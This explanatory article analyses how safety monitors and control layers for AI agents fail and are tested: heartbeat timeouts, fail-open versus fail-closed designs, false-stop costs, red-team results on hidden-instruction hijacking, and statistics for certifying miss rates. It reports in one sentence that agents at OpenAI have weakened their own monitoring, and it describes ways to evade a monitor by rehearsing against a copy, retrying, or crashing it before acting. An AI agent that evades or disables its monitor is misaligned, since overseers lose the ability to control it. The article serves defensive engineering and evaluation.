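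The control layer can watch for a heartbeat, a regular signal like the one a safety island checks for, and act if none arrives before a timeout. Suppose the monitor sends a heartbeat every second and the network loses 1 per cent of them at random. If the control layer stops the system after one missing signal, it will cause about 864 false stops a day. If it waits for three missing signals in a row, it will cause about one false stop every 12 days, but it will take three seconds to react instead of one. Real networks tend to lose signals in bursts, so the improvement is usually smaller.

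Timeouts can also prolong an outage. During the AWS failure, the system that manages Amazon's servers lost regular contact with them and stopped using them for new work, even though they were healthy. When the database returned, the system tried to renew contact with all of them at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and restoring full contact took another three hours. Later, health checks removed working equipment from service because its network settings had not arrived yet. AWS now plans to limit how much equipment these checks can remove at once. A control layer could limit false stops in the same way, but it would fail open once it reached the limit.

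A heartbeat shows that a monitor is running, but not that its output is valid. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. In October the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not start and the site turned away legitimate customers. For a safety monitor, it would be worse if the control layer made the opposite mistake and accepted a garbled verdict as permission. The control layer should treat any invalid response as a missing one.

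#### What a false stop costs

Owners choose to fail open mainly because false stops are disruptive. Anthropic reduces the disruption by having the classifier refuse a single action, after which Claude usually finds another way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over. If nobody is present, the program ends. The classifier blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions, so a harmless session would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 actions on average. With the first pass alone, it would reach 20 after about 235, and many users would probably switch the monitor off.

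In a car, a needless emergency stop can be dangerous, because sudden braking on a clear motorway may cause a collision. Yang and Wang's monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but they calculate that the true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. They suggest milder responses where the danger allows, such as slowing down and alerting the driver, or switching to a simpler backup controller.

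Some systems have no safe way to stop, like the walking robot that falls when it loses power. A patient still needs monitoring when the heart monitor fails, and emergencies continue when a city's dispatch computers crash. The dispatchers in Phoenix and Portland kept the service going by hand, which takes trained people and regular practice. Without such a fallback, protection is lost for as long as the system is down, so the case for a qualified platform is much stronger than for an AI agent that can be paused safely.

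### Adversaries choose the demands

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) assumes that emergencies occur independently of the monitor's weaknesses. This is reasonable for a coolant leak, but an attacker may look for inputs that a neural network misclassifies. Suppose a monitor misses 5 per cent of dangerous actions, and an attacker can rehearse against a copy of it. The attacker will discard the actions that the copy catches and use one that it misses, so the miss rate in the real attack approaches 100 per cent.

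Repeated attempts make it easier to get past a monitor, even without rehearsal. If each attempt has an independent 11 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30 per cent. Auto mode's limit of three refusals in a row is partly a defence against this.

An attacker can also choose when to act. Downtime of 0.1 per cent is negligible if emergencies happen at random, but not if an AI agent can crash the monitor before it acts. Agents at OpenAI have already weakened their own monitoring. Failing closed, which means stopping the system whenever the monitor fails, removes this advantage, but it also lets an attacker easily stop the system by crashing the monitor.

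A monitor's miss rate against attackers depends on the particular attack and the particular defence. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic saw some of the successful attacks and strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the stronger version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns against reading the 7 per cent as the miss rate in ordinary use. A more skilful attacker could also get more than 7 per cent of attacks past the classifier.

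Another test shows that a perfect score can be weak evidence that a monitor works. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try to hijack coding agents with hidden instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode's classifier had almost no successful attacks to prevent, because even without auto mode the attacks succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

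The same test is more informative about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 137 times in 720 without a monitor and 42 times with OpenAI's Auto-review, so the monitor cut successful attacks to about a third. OpenAI has since released a new version, which could change the result.

### How many test events a claim needs

The number of tests needed to support a claimed miss rate follows from one line of probability. A monitor that misses a share p of events passes n independent tests with this probability:

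chance of no miss = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence that the true miss rate is below p, this chance must be at most 0.05. For p = 0.01, n must be at least 299. The last column of the table allows for one miss.

| Claimed miss rate | Events needed with no miss | Events needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Repeating a scenario gives much less evidence than testing a new one. The 720 attacks on each Claude model were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If every run were independent and no attacks succeeded, the attack success rate would be below about 0.4 per cent. If the repeats added no evidence, the upper limit would be about 4 per cent. The correct limit is probably somewhere between the two.

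The events must also include the conditions that could stop the platform. Replaying 299 recorded accidents on a healthy server tests only the model, so the owner still has to find out how often a real accident would cut the power or overload the network. To test a pair of monitors, the owner should run both on the same events and count the events that both miss. If each misses 50 events in 1,000, independent monitors should both miss two or three, while monitors with a beta factor of 0.1 would both miss about seven.

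*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to certify much lower failure rates. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs, and the developer would then show by random sampling that the model fails less often than that on those inputs. An outsider could repeat the test without seeing inside the model. The paper's example is an automatic braking system with a limit of one failure in a billion.

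Fixing the target first is sound, but that limit is out of reach with the proposed formula. The method averages results over many sampled inputs and calculates the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general rule for the error of an average. Reducing that margin to one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, or 73 years of testing at a billion inputs a second. For a 1 per cent miss rate at 95 per cent confidence, the same inequality requires about 15,000 inputs, compared with 299 in the table.

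Levy and Perl's certificate would cover only inputs within the stated range and would exclude deliberate attacks. The developer would also have to repeat the sampling after every material update.
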